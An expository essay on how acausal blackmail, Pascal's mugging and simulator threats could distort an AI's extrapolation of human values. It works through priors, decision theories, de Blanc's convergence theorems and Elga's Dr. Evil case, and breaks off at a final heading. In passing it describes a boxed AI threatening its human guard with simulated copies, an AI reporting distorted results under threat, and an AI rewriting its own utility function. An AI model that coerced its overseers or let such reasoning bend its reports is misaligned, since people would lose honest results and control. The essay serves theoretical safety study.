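# Acausal blackmail and Pascal's mugging during AI value extrapolation

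## What value extrapolation is and where a threat can enter it

Value extrapolation means computing what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and reflected longer, so that an AI can act on the result. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, should do whatever people's extrapolated wishes would agree on.

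The result of the extrapolation determines what the AI will pursue, so anyone who can distort the computation gains influence over everything the AI does afterwards. One way to distort it is acausal blackmail, a threat that works without contact because each side predicts the other's policy. Another is Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of a vast but finite payoff outweighs every ordinary consideration. Both exploit how an AI makes decisions, so an AI may be vulnerable even if its builders chose the right aim for it.

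### Coherent extrapolated volition

Value extrapolation starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Suppose a friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you expect your friend would have asked for it if they had seen inside the refrigerator. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia article on the proposal of that name, treats this as extrapolation, in which you take your model of your friend's mind, add a fact your friend lacked, and infer what they would then want.

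The article proposes extrapolating a mind by giving it more knowledge, more arguments to consider, and more self-knowledge. After a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations, a man bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of goodness of heart, might stop after discovering how much of the motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them. An AI would take all three kinds of change much further than a friend could. Along the way, it would compute the reflection of idealized versions of real people, referred to here as modelled people.

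The word "coherent" refers to combining individuals' extrapolated wishes into humanity's. Nearly everyone, on reflection, would presumably still object to a machine that turns people into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People may never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should not interfere there. Yudkowsky wanted wishes weighed by strength and clarity rather than decided by majority vote, so a firm wish among 10% of humanity might offset a slight and muddled one among 60%. He also wanted the system to require more agreement for steering people into a particular future than for ruling one out.

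Arbital's article describes CEV as far too hard for anyone's first advanced AI and proposes it as a target for the second, after a more limited system has dealt with the immediate danger. More recently, *Positive Alignment* (2026) drops the assumption that human flourishing extrapolates to a single coherent endpoint, and *Position* (2026) proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated wishes could not override. CEV is still the natural place to study threats because it gives the computed answer so much authority.

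### What the AI needs before it can begin

Somebody has to write the first procedure for working out what people would want, which Yudkowsky called the initial dynamic. That procedure has to give good answers to very hard questions before it can improve itself because, as he wrote, "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." *Position* points out that the phrase "if we knew more" presupposes that the machine doing the extrapolating is accurate and competent. The phrase also presupposes a prior and a decision theory.

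A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to hypotheses before it sees any evidence. To give the modelled people more knowledge, the AI must first judge what the facts probably are, and it needs a prior to do so because any body of evidence fits many hypotheses. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) starts from Solomonoff's 1964 work, which considers every computable environment and favours the simple ones. Under the Solomonoff prior, a hypothesis $h$ gets a weight proportional to $2^{-K(h)}$, where $K(h)$ is the length in bits of its shortest description. Ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. A short description can still specify an enormous world, and *Pascal's Mugging*, the essay that gave the problem its name, exploits this.

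A decision theory takes an agent from beliefs and goals to choices. The main candidates all maximize expected utility, the sum of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_j P(o_j \text{ if } a)\,U(o_j)$$

Here $a$ is the action, the $o_j$ are the outcomes and $U$ measures how good each outcome is. An action with a one-in-four chance of an outcome with utility 100, and utility 0 otherwise, has an expected utility of 25. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) trace the difference between the decision theories to how they interpret the word "if".

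A prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy illustrates the differences. Each must choose to cooperate or defect without communicating with the other. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the action whose causal effects are best, given what the agent has observed. A CDT agent cannot affect the copy's move, so it treats that move as fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating yields $2p$ and defecting yields $2p+1$. So the agent defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1.

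An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. If it learned that it had cooperated, it would also learn that its copy had, so it cooperates and gets 2.

An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. An FDT agent also cooperates with its copy, because both run the same procedure. Unlike an EDT agent, it ignores correlations that do not come from the procedure itself.

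Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the policy, a mapping from observations to actions, that looks best from its prior. It then follows that policy whatever it observes, even when another action now looks better. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a formulation of FDT that also ranks policies, so the two theories overlap considerably.

Philosophers disagree about whether either is an advance. The decision theorist Schwarz, a critic of FDT, cites the standard view that a person would be better off irrational in some situations, including blackmail. If that view is right, CDT agents' losing money to blackmailers does not show that CDT is the wrong account of rational choice, though it would still be a reason not to build a CDT agent.

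Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that even a clever AI would only partly repair a poor decision theory by itself. A CDT agent that expects to face a copy of itself tomorrow will rewrite itself today to cooperate, because the rewrite causes both versions to cooperate. Once the copy exists, an agent that hasn't done this sees nothing to gain from rewriting itself, because it treats the copy's decision about rewriting as independent of its own. The agent therefore fixes itself only for predicaments that begin after the fix, and anyone who already holds its original code can place it in one that began earlier.

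In value extrapolation, a mistake can corrupt the standard the AI would use to correct it. An AI with a settled goal doesn't have this problem when it makes a factual mistake. If it misjudges the strength of a bridge and the bridge falls, it still wants the bridge standing and can learn from the error. In extrapolation, however, the output becomes the goal. Suppose a bad prior leads the AI to overrate a threatener's power, and the wishes it computes shift to suit that threatener. When the AI later reviews its prior, it judges it by those wishes and finds nothing worth correcting. Yudkowsky intended the first extrapolated result to be able to rewrite the procedure that produced it, which lets a good start improve but can also entrench a bad one. He granted that different satisfactory starting points might settle into different self-consistent results. A bad starting point can also lead to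 a self-consistent result, so self-consistency doesn't show that the start was sound.

Outside checks offer limited protection. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to stop and call a programmer, or shut down, if the extrapolation became too chaotic, but a threat may distort the answer without causing chaos. He also considered a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and decides only whether to proceed. But even a good future would contain something that horrifies people today, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800. The judge's alarm is therefore weak evidence of error, and a modest distortion may cause no alarm. Arbital's article adds that looking at the outcome tempts the builders to override results they dislike, and that the simulated future might contain material that would harm the viewer's mind.

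### Threats, offers, warnings and lies

A threat is a policy of harming someone unless they comply, which the threatener adopts because it expects the policy to change what they do. Soares and Fallenstein describe an honest researcher who can predict the behaviour of a wealthy AI that trades on the stock market. The researcher has a virus that, once released, will cost the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. Since the researcher would also lose money if the AI refused, the only reason to release the virus is to make the AI pay, and the researcher releases it only when sure that the AI will.

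A trade offer also aims to change what someone does. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city, but only if the traveller will pay $1,000 on arrival. A traveller who refuses is no worse off than if the driver had never come, whereas the AI that refuses to pay after the virus is out ends up worse off than if the researcher had ignored it.

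Warnings are easier to separate from threats. Someone who tells a motorist that the bridge ahead is down did not break it to make the motorist turn round, and it stays down whether or not the motorist listens. A fair test is whether the speaker would have arranged the harm even if certain that nobody would respond, since a threatener would not have.

Deception about the facts works by creating false beliefs, which better evidence corrects. But a threat can be entirely truthful. Soares and Fallenstein make the researcher in their example famous for honesty because the AI has to believe the message. Giving the modelled people more knowledge therefore protects them against lies, but does not by itself protect them against a truthful threat.

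Some schemes extract money without a threat or a lie. In another case from Soares and Fallenstein, the AI sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million on request. The researcher sends the request only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and the AI would refuse, and the message explains all this. An EDT agent pays because paying is evidence that there is no scandal, even though it has no effect on whether there is one. An agent disposed to pay loses $100 million in 99.6% of cases and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.2 million. An agent disposed to refuse loses $0.6 million on average. The researcher never harms anyone, so a rule that only screened out threats would miss this case.

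Telling a threat from an offer requires a baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise, and *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* doubts that anyone can derive one from the payoffs. Without a baseline, refraining from harm looks just like doing good, as in the post's example of "a charitable gift of not blowing up your car". The post conjectures that "blackmail" is merely how a mind's advice not to cooperate feels from the inside. If so, a machine instructed to refuse blackmail would still have to work out when not to cooperate. The doubt about baselines seems too pessimistic in the case of the virus, where the baseline is a world in which the researcher stayed at home. It has more force where two parties have always had power over each other and no history shows what either would have done alone.

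### Three points of entry

A threat can enter most directly through the AI's own choices. During the extrapolation, the AI decides which hypotheses to take seriously and what to report. An agent that predicts those decisions can threaten harm in response to the ones it dislikes. It can do this from a distance, through acausal blackmail, or as a simulator, which runs copies of the AI that cannot tell whether they are the original.

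A threat can also enter through the people the AI models, even if the AI itself would never yield. The AI has to work out faithfully what each modelled person would want, and extrapolation gives that person everything the AI knows, including what it knows about distant agents who make threats. If the person would give in to a threat, they come to want what the threatener wants, and the AI records the wish as genuine. Arbital's article already allows for modelled people who react to their situation. In one of its designs, the AI extrapolates the project's contributors separately, and they vote on the first extrapolation. The AI must delete any worry about that vote from the minds of the people in the first extrapolation, so that the vote cannot sway them in advance.

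The modelled people can also threaten each other when they bargain. Their wishes conflict, so some procedure has to combine them. One candidate is Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, originally a way to weigh rival ethical theories, in which each party uses its limited influence on the questions it cares about most. People who sincerely want to harm others may gain leverage even without making threats. In a 2023 note to the Arbital article, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection that one starting point for the negotiation could let a small minority who want to harm everyone else take control of the whole future.

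### A numerical case

An AI has finished its extrapolation and can report either an honest result, worth 100, or a distorted one, worth 90. A threatener prefers the distorted result and has a policy of inflicting a harm that would lower utility by 1,000 if the AI reports the honest one. All three figures are on the same utility scale, which measures how good things are for the real people whose wishes the AI set out to find. The case does not specify how likely the threatener is to exist or to carry out the threat.

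## How a tiny chance of a huge payoff can control a decision

In the numerical case, the AI loses 10 if it reports the distorted result, and the threatener can make it lose 1,000 if it reports the honest one. Let $p$ be the probability that the threatener exists and carries out the threat. The expected loss from honesty is then $1{,}000p$, so complying is better only if $p$ is above 1%. An AI that puts $p$ far below 1% for a distant threatener will report the honest result.

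A bigger threat lowers the bar. For a threatened loss $L$, the break-even probability is $10/L$. Suppose the threatened loss is $10^{30}$ and the AI gives the threat a probability of $10^{-20}$. The expected loss is

$$10^{-20}\times 10^{30}=10^{10},$$

against a cost of 10 for complying. The AI complies, though it is almost certain that nobody is there to punish it. It would still comply if the probability were a hundred million times smaller.

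A threatener can therefore gain influence either by becoming more believable or by threatening something worse, and threatening something worse takes no extra effort. A worse threat can have more influence because, under the Solomonoff prior, the probability the AI assigns to a threat doesn't always fall as fast as the threat grows.

### Vast payoffs with short descriptions

Yudkowsky made this argument in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*, using a notation for very large numbers invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

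$$3\uparrow 3=3^3=27$$

$$3\uparrow\uparrow 3=3^{(3^3)}=3^{27}=7{,}625{,}597{,}484{,}987$$

$$3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3=3\uparrow\uparrow(3\uparrow\uparrow 3)$$

The last of these is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. The known universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms, far too few to write the number out in decimal, but a very short program can define it.

In Yudkowsky's story, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ people if he doesn't get it. For him to have such powers, our world must be a simulation inside a larger one that can run enormous computations, and he must be in contact with someone outside. A program that specifies all this is longer than you would guess from the stranger's sentence, and every extra bit halves its prior weight. If the program takes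 a million bits, its weight is about $10^{-301{,}030}$. Multiplying $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ by that weight still gives a number that nobody could tell apart from $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$.

The Solomonoff prior depends on a program's length, not on how much time or memory it needs, so adding people to the scenario can reduce the prior very little. To specify $10^n$, a program needs little more than the binary digits of $n$, which is about 10 bits when $n$ is a thousand and 20 when $n$ is a million. Increasing the payoff from $10^{1{,}000}$ to $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ therefore divides the prior by roughly a thousand and multiplies the payoff by $10^{999{,}000}$.

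*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, compares the possible rates at which a reward's probability shrinks as its size grows. If the probability shrinks more slowly than the reward grows, a mugger whose offer is refused can raise it until the agent accepts, then repeat the deal until the agent has nothing left. If the probability shrinks at least as fast as the reward grows, an agent that turns down a small offer also turns down a larger one.

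One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that anyone who can imagine $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ deaths can also imagine a probability of one in $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$. Yudkowsky replied that an AI has to calculate its probabilities and cannot pick whichever ones are convenient. Under the Solomonoff prior, a hypothesis gets a weight of $1/N$ only if its shortest description is about $\log_2 N$ bits long. The stranger's threat has a far shorter description than that, so giving it a probability of one in $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ would require a different prior, such as one that explicitly penalizes large stakes.

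Another reader suggested that a death might matter less when very many others have already died. This works only if utility is bounded, meaning that it has a lowest possible value. Otherwise the stranger can threaten a quantity of lost utility instead of a number of deaths, so how deaths convert into utility doesn't matter.

### Bostrom's version

In Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal instead of threatening him. Pascal values happy days of life in proportion to their number, with no upper limit, and the contents of his wallet are worth one happy day. He thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet. The promise has an expected value of 100 happy days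 and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over.

When Pascal wonders whether he is confused about infinity, the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". The argument therefore doesn't depend on infinite rewards, which cause difficulties of their own.

Pascal makes the avoidable mistake of stating his probability before he hears the size of the promise. He was more careful earlier in the dialogue, when he gave the mugger one chance in a thousand of repaying ten times the wallet's contents and a much lower chance of repaying two thousand times. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* discusses an objection from the philosopher Peter Baumann, who thought it implausible that the probability of a payout should be independent of its size. The objection is fair against Pascal but weaker against Yudkowsky's version, where the stranger names the number first and the AI's probability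 can depend on it. Even then, the probability falls too slowly to offset the larger payoff.

The two versions also call for different defences. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an agent could answer Yudkowsky's stranger by committing to ignore all blackmail. Bostrom's mugger offers a trade, so the same commitment would not stop him. The numerical case could also be rewritten as a trade, with a promised gain of $10^{30}$ for the distorted result, without changing the arithmetic.

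Philosophers use the term fanaticism for preferring any gamble with a tiny chance of a large enough payoff to a sure modest good. Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. An agent is reckless if, for any guaranteed finite payoff $x$ and any positive probability $p$, there is a finite prize $y$ large enough that the agent would give up $x$ for a chance $p$ of winning $y$. An agent that is reckless about years of happy life would give up a guaranteed 100 more years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite lifespan, even though it would almost certainly die at once. Any agent that maximizes an unbounded utility function is reckless, because there is always a payoff with more than $1/p$ times the utility of $x$.

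### When no option has an expected utility

So far the AI has compared one large threat with one small loss. An AI that uses its full prior must add up the probability-weighted payoffs under every hypothesis, and that sum may be undefined.

The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, modelled the environment as an unknown function that takes an input from the agent and returns an output. The agent has tried finitely many inputs. It is now considering an untested input $k$, whose expected utility is

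$$EU(k)=\sum_f p(f)\,U(f(k)).$$

The sum runs over every hypothesis $f$ that the agent considers. De Blanc assumed that these include every computable function that fits the data, and that some computable formula gives a positive lower limit for each one's probability. The Solomonoff prior meets this condition because one can always describe the $n$th program by stating $n$, so its weight never falls below a constant times $1/n^2$. De Blanc also assumed that the absolute value of the agent's utility is always at least as large as some computable function with no upper limit. Under these conditions, the sum does not converge for any untested input.

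The proof uses a function that no computable function can stay above. With all programs numbered, let $B(x)$ be the largest output that any of the first $x$ programs produces on input $k$, leaving out those that never finish. Suppose some computable function $F$ stayed above $B$ everywhere. Then a program could look up its own number, $m$, and output $F(m)$. But $B(m)$ would then be at least $F(m)$, which contradicts the assumption. So $B$ rises above every computable function infinitely often.

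De Blanc then turned program number $n$ into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has observed. For the untested input, it predicts an output whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the number that program $n$ produces. A computer can find such an output by searching, because the lower limit on utility is computable and unbounded. The construction is mechanical, so the lower limit on the hypothesis's probability is also a computable function of $n$, and so is its reciprocal. $B$ exceeds this reciprocal infinitely often, so infinitely many hypotheses have a utility of at least $1/p$ in absolute value, where $p$ is the hypothesis's probability. Each of them adds or subtracts at least 1 in the expected utility sum, so the sum cannot converge, because the terms of a convergent sum must shrink towards zero. A bounded utility function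 always gives a convergent sum, so a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, and whose utility depends on the entire infinite sequence of its perceptions. If, for any number, a program can examine the opening stretch of some sequence and guarantee that the sequence's utility exceeds that number, then every policy has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined. If the program can also guarantee arbitrarily low utilities, every policy's expected utility is undefined. In either case, the agent has no basis for choosing, because it cannot rank policies whose expected utilities are all infinite or undefined.

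The St. Petersburg gamble, an eighteenth-century coin game, is a simple example of an infinite expected payoff. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the game pays $2^n$ if that happens on toss $n$. The probability of this is $2^{-n}$, so each possible value of $n$ contributes 1 to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite. As *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out, a 50% chance of playing also has an infinite expected payoff, and so does the game with every payoff doubled. The paper proposes a finer scale of infinite values that distinguishes these gambles. But a tiny chance of an infinite payoff still outranks every finite good on that scale, so an agent that uses it is no less fanatical.

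De Blanc's result holds even if nobody makes a threat, because the expected-utility sum for every option already includes the troublesome hypotheses. A reader discussing Yudkowsky's essay observed that "you can pascal-mug yourself" just by wondering whether one of your actions decides the fate of $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ people.

A real AI could not add up infinitely many hypotheses, so it would have to stop somewhere, and its choice would depend on where it stopped. Suppose the AI in the numerical case considers the hypotheses below in order, keeping a running total of honesty's advantage over distortion. The probabilities and stakes are invented, but as in the proof, the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink.

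| Hypothesis added | Probability | Advantage of honesty if true | Running total | Result the AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is watching | almost 1 | 10 | 10 | Honest |
| An agent punishes honesty | $10^{-20}$ | $-10^{30}$ | about $-10^{10}$ | Distorted |
| A stronger agent rewards honesty | $10^{-30}$ | $10^{50}$ | about $10^{20}$ | Honest |
| A still stronger agent punishes honesty | $10^{-40}$ | $-10^{80}$ | about $-10^{40}$ | Distorted |

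More thought normally brings an estimate closer to the truth. But here each new line of reasoning overturns all the earlier ones, and the AI never reaches a point where it can safely ignore the ones it hasn't considered.

### How far the theorems reach

De Blanc considered the weakest assumption in his 2009 paper to be that utility depends only on perceptions. He compared it to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of about the people themselves. An AI that extrapolates values should care about the real people, so his theorem does not determine whether its expected utilities exist. That depends on its particular utility function. Whether the utility function is computable also matters. De Blanc describes an agent that values each sequence of perceptions by the length of its shortest description. Its utility has no upper limit, but every policy has a finite expected utility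 because long descriptions are improbable enough.

*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a post on the same forum, gives a different argument that doesn't rely on perceptions or the Solomonoff prior. It starts from a series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, and a lottery that gives the worst of them with probability 1/2, the next with probability 1/4, the next with 1/8, and so on. Replacing any prize with a coin flip between the next better prize and the worst one is an improvement, since a 1/2 chance of something more than twice as good beats the original prize. But if every prize is replaced this way, the probabilities add up to the same lottery as before, so an agent that accepts every improvement must prefer the lottery to itself.

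A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* argues that the problem lies in the combination of utilities and probabilities, and that unbounded utility is tolerable as long as extremely good and bad outcomes are sufficiently unlikely. That seems right, and it explains why the Solomonoff prior works so badly with an unbounded utility function. The prior was designed to give every computable possibility some probability, so it never makes extreme outcomes unlikely enough.

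AIXI, the standard mathematical model of an ideal agent, avoids the problem because its utility function is bounded. Marcus Hutter introduced the model in 2000. It uses a version of the Solomonoff prior to maximize expected reward over all computable environments. No computer could run it, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats it as the upper limit of general intelligence. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) lets AIXI pursue many goals besides reward, but requires its utility function to be continuous, so that histories with a long enough shared beginning have nearly equal utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. The condition also makes the utility function bounded, because AIXI has finitely many actions and kinds of percept, and every continuous function on the resulting space of histories is bounded. AIXI's good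 behaviour is therefore no evidence that an agent with unbounded values could use the same prior safely.

### The objection that opposite possibilities cancel

Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay replied, as most people would, that the stranger might instead kill everyone if he does get the five dollars. Similarly, typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause a catastrophe in some world outside ours, or prevent one. Nobody refrains from typing it, because the two possibilities seem to cancel out.

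A similar answer works against Pascal's original wager, in which belief in God brings an infinite reward. Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. If both rewards are infinite, they are the same size, and one can argue that they cancel. Finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match. Let $p_1$ be the probability that honesty triggers a loss of $L$, and $p_2$ the probability that distortion does. The expected loss from honesty, over and above that from distortion, is

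$$(p_1-p_2)\,L.$$

The difference between the two probabilities, multiplied by the loss $L$, must be smaller than 10 in size for the ordinary harm from distortion to matter. With $L=10^{30}$, the two probabilities must agree to within $10^{-29}$. If each is about $10^{-20}$, they must match to one part in a billion. With a loss of $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$, they would have to match to more decimal places than anyone could write down.

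Nothing in the calculation gives the two hypotheses equal weight. Their shortest descriptions differ in length, and those lengths depend on the programming language in which the AI writes its hypotheses. If the hypothesis that honesty is punished is ten bits shorter than the other in the chosen language, it gets 1,024 times the weight. A designer might choose the language for convenience and never learn that this choice decided the outcome. Even AIXI is sensitive to choices of this kind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites proofs that a badly chosen universal prior can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, however much it observes.

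The stranger's words also count as evidence. One reader argued that people keep their word more often than chance, so the threat makes deaths more likely if the victim refuses. Another replied that a being from outside the Matrix may not resemble people, and that someone with such an obvious motive to lie deserves no trust. Either could be right about whether the threat makes refusal more dangerous, but Yudkowsky answered that this doesn't matter, because the possible deaths of $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ people control the AI's decision equally whether it finds refusal or payment slightly safer. In the numerical case, an AI of this kind might report the honest result, but only because of a tiny imbalance between two far-fetched scenarios. Anyone who knew about the imbalance could exploit it by demanding the opposite of what they wanted.

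A designer could try to build in the symmetry by pairing every hypothesis with one of equal weight and opposite payoff, but any evidence that bears on only one of a pair would break it. Even with perfect pairs, a sum of infinitely many terms that do not shrink has no definite total, because adding them pair by pair gives zero while adding them in another order can give a different result.

Cancellation is still a good reply to the stranger. He has not shown that paying him is the best use of five dollars, since giving the money to a hospital also has some tiny chance of saving an enormous number of people. But the reply only changes which remote possibility controls the decision, and gives the AI no reason to go back to ordinary considerations.

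### The effect on an extrapolation

Most people would refuse the stranger without doing a calculation. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but that a computer runs its code without checking whether the result is reasonable. Value extrapolation might seem to supply that check, because if nearly everyone would refuse, the AI could record the refusal as part of what people want.

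Extrapolation is supposed to correct reactions that would not survive more knowledge and better argument, so the AI must decide whether this refusal is good sense or a failure to grasp large numbers. Yudkowsky could not say what criterion lay behind his own refusal, and he wondered whether he was the one making the mistake. If the AI decides by expected utility, the vast stakes will determine its answer here too. Suppose one of the modelled people cares about every life equally and, after hearing the AI's probabilities, reasons as Pascal does. Their considered wish would shift from their children or their city to whichever hypothesis contains the most lives, and the AI would record that wish as sincere.

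The AI might also try to solve this problem by changing its own values. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) imagines an AI that wants only paperclips. An agent claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips throughout it, and the AI gives in even though it puts the probability that the threat is real at $10^{-12}$. The paper suggests that such an AI might rewrite its utility function so that it no longer has a reason to give in. But the AI would judge the rewrite by its current values. By those values, becoming immune to threats would help if it discouraged muggers but would be disastrous if a threat were real, so the same tiny probabilities would govern the decision. An AI extrapolating human values has a further difficulty, because its task is to find out what people value, and it would fail at that task if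 it changed those values to keep tiny probabilities from controlling its decisions.

Without intervention, an AI of this kind would base its conclusions on whichever hypothesis had the largest payoff it could state. That hypothesis would depend on the AI's memory and running time, and on who had been suggesting hypotheses to it. Two copies with the same evidence about the same people could reach opposite conclusions about what those people wish for, because one had enough memory to state a larger payoff.

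## How a distant agent or simulator could threaten an AI it never contacts

Unlike Yudkowsky's stranger, who makes his threat in person, a threatener in a distant galaxy or one that will exist only centuries from now cannot communicate with its victim. The victim has to work out alone that the threat exists. *Roko's basilisk*, an online encyclopedia entry about the best-known threat of this kind, illustrates the idea with two agents who live at different times. Alice lives first and knows the complete program that Bob will run. The program makes Bob do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice can therefore predict what Bob will do, and she leaves him the money even though he does not yet exist.

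### What acausal blackmail requires

A threat like Bob's works only under these conditions:

1. The victim models the threatener. Alice must know Bob's program, or know enough about agents like him to expect the threat.
2. The threatener models the victim. Bob can see whether the money arrived, but a threatener who will never observe the victim has to predict what it does.
3. The threat is conditional. If Bob would harm Alice whatever she did, she would gain nothing by paying.
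4. The threatener can afford to carry out the threat. The policy has to bring in more than the punishments cost.
5. The victim's policy responds to the threat. If Alice would refuse whatever Bob's program contained, threatening her would get Bob nothing, which is why some theorists want an AI to adopt refusal as a policy.

If Bob used CDT, he could not blackmail Alice. By the time he exists she has already decided, so he would see nothing to gain from punishing her, and Alice would know this from his program. If he used FDT or UDT, he could reason that Alice has in effect run his program in her head, so whatever it decides also settles what she foresaw. CDT can also protect a victim who uses it. If the harm depends on a prediction the threatener has already made, the victim sees that its choice cannot change the prediction and ignores the threat.

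Suppose the AI in the numerical case does treat its report as linked to the threatener's prediction, and takes the threatener's policy as a fixed fact about the world. The honest result is worth 100, the distorted one 90, and the punishment costs 1,000. Let $t$ be the probability that a threatener exists, has this policy and would carry it out. Let $a$ be the probability that it predicts the AI's report correctly, whichever report the AI makes. Then

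$$EU(\text{honest})=100-1{,}000\,t\,a$$

$$EU(\text{distorted})=90-1{,}000\,t\,(1-a)$$

The AI does better by complying when $t(2a-1)$ is above 1%. For a perfect predictor, $a=1$, so the AI gives in once the chance of punishment exceeds 1%, as before. If the AI is certain about the threatener's existence and policy, a predictor that is right 51% of the time is good enough, so the threatener may need only a rough model of the AI. It is much harder to see how the AI could become confident about an agent it has never had contact with.

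### The simulator's version

A simulator runs copies of the AI, waits for them to report, and inflicts the harm whenever a copy reports honestly, so it doesn't need to predict the report. An AI that may be one of the copies has a reason to comply even under CDT, because an honest report could cause the harm.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga (2004) bears on how seriously the AI should take the possibility that it is a copy. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, tells him that it has made a duplicate of him whose experiences match his at every moment. The Force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Dr. Evil doesn't care about duplicates, but he cannot tell whether he is one. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should give the two possibilities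 equal probability and surrender.

Elga supports this with a case in which researchers duplicate a sleeping man, Al, and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss has no effect on the duplication. If Al learned on waking that he was Al, he would learn nothing about the coin, so "Al and tails" must be nine times as probable as "Al and heads". In a variant, the researchers let only Al wake if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes has still learned nothing about the coin, so "duplicate and tails" is also nine times as probable as "Al and heads". "Al and tails" and "duplicate and tails" are therefore equally probable, and the same holds for the two heads possibilities.

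Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference*, rejects the principle, arguing that it confuses uncertainty (roughly, not knowing the odds) with risk (knowing them), and that such principles lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. The step in which only one man wakes is also open to doubt. Someone who already had reason to think he was Al would take waking up as evidence of heads, so the 10% figure may assume the equality that Elga wants to prove.

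If Elga is right, the threshold is easy to calculate. Suppose there are $m$ unsimulated AIs in the same state and a simulator runs $n$ indistinguishable copies. The AI's probability of being one of the simulator's copies is

$$s=\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

An honest report then has an expected utility of $100-1{,}000s$, against 90 for a distorted one, so the AI reaches the threshold when $s$ is 1%, or one simulated copy for every 99 unsimulated ones. Many unsimulated copies could exist if the universe is so large that distant civilizations build identical AIs. If there is only one, a single simulated copy raises $s$ to 50%, and any harm above 20 is then enough for the threat to work. *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a version by Stuart Armstrong in which an AI locked in a box threatens its human guard with a million simulated copies of the guard. With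 that many copies, the harm has to be only slightly greater than the loss from complying.

The calculation assumes that a report has the same value inside a simulation as outside. If a report inside a simulation helps nobody, distorting it does no harm there, and the threshold falls slightly, to one simulated copy for every 100 unsimulated ones. The simulator also has to threaten something the AI cares about. Dr. Evil is afraid of torture, but an AI that cares only about real people would not fear for itself, so the simulator would have to be able to harm real people, or simulated people whose suffering the AI counts.

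Elga's principle covers only copies that exist in the same possible world. He calls it absurd to give equal probability to every scenario that would feel the same, such as being a brain in a vat in some other possible world. The AI must therefore first judge the probability $q$ that the simulator exists, then multiply $q$ by $n/(n+m)$ to get its probability of being a copy. If $q$ is below 1%, no number of copies will make the AI give in to a threatened harm of 1,000. This protection disappears if the AI favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers like itself they contain, as some philosophers recommend. Under that rule, if a simulator had a one-in-10,000 chance of existing and would run a million copies, a lone AI would be about 99% sure that it was simulated.

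### Simulation as a way to protect humans

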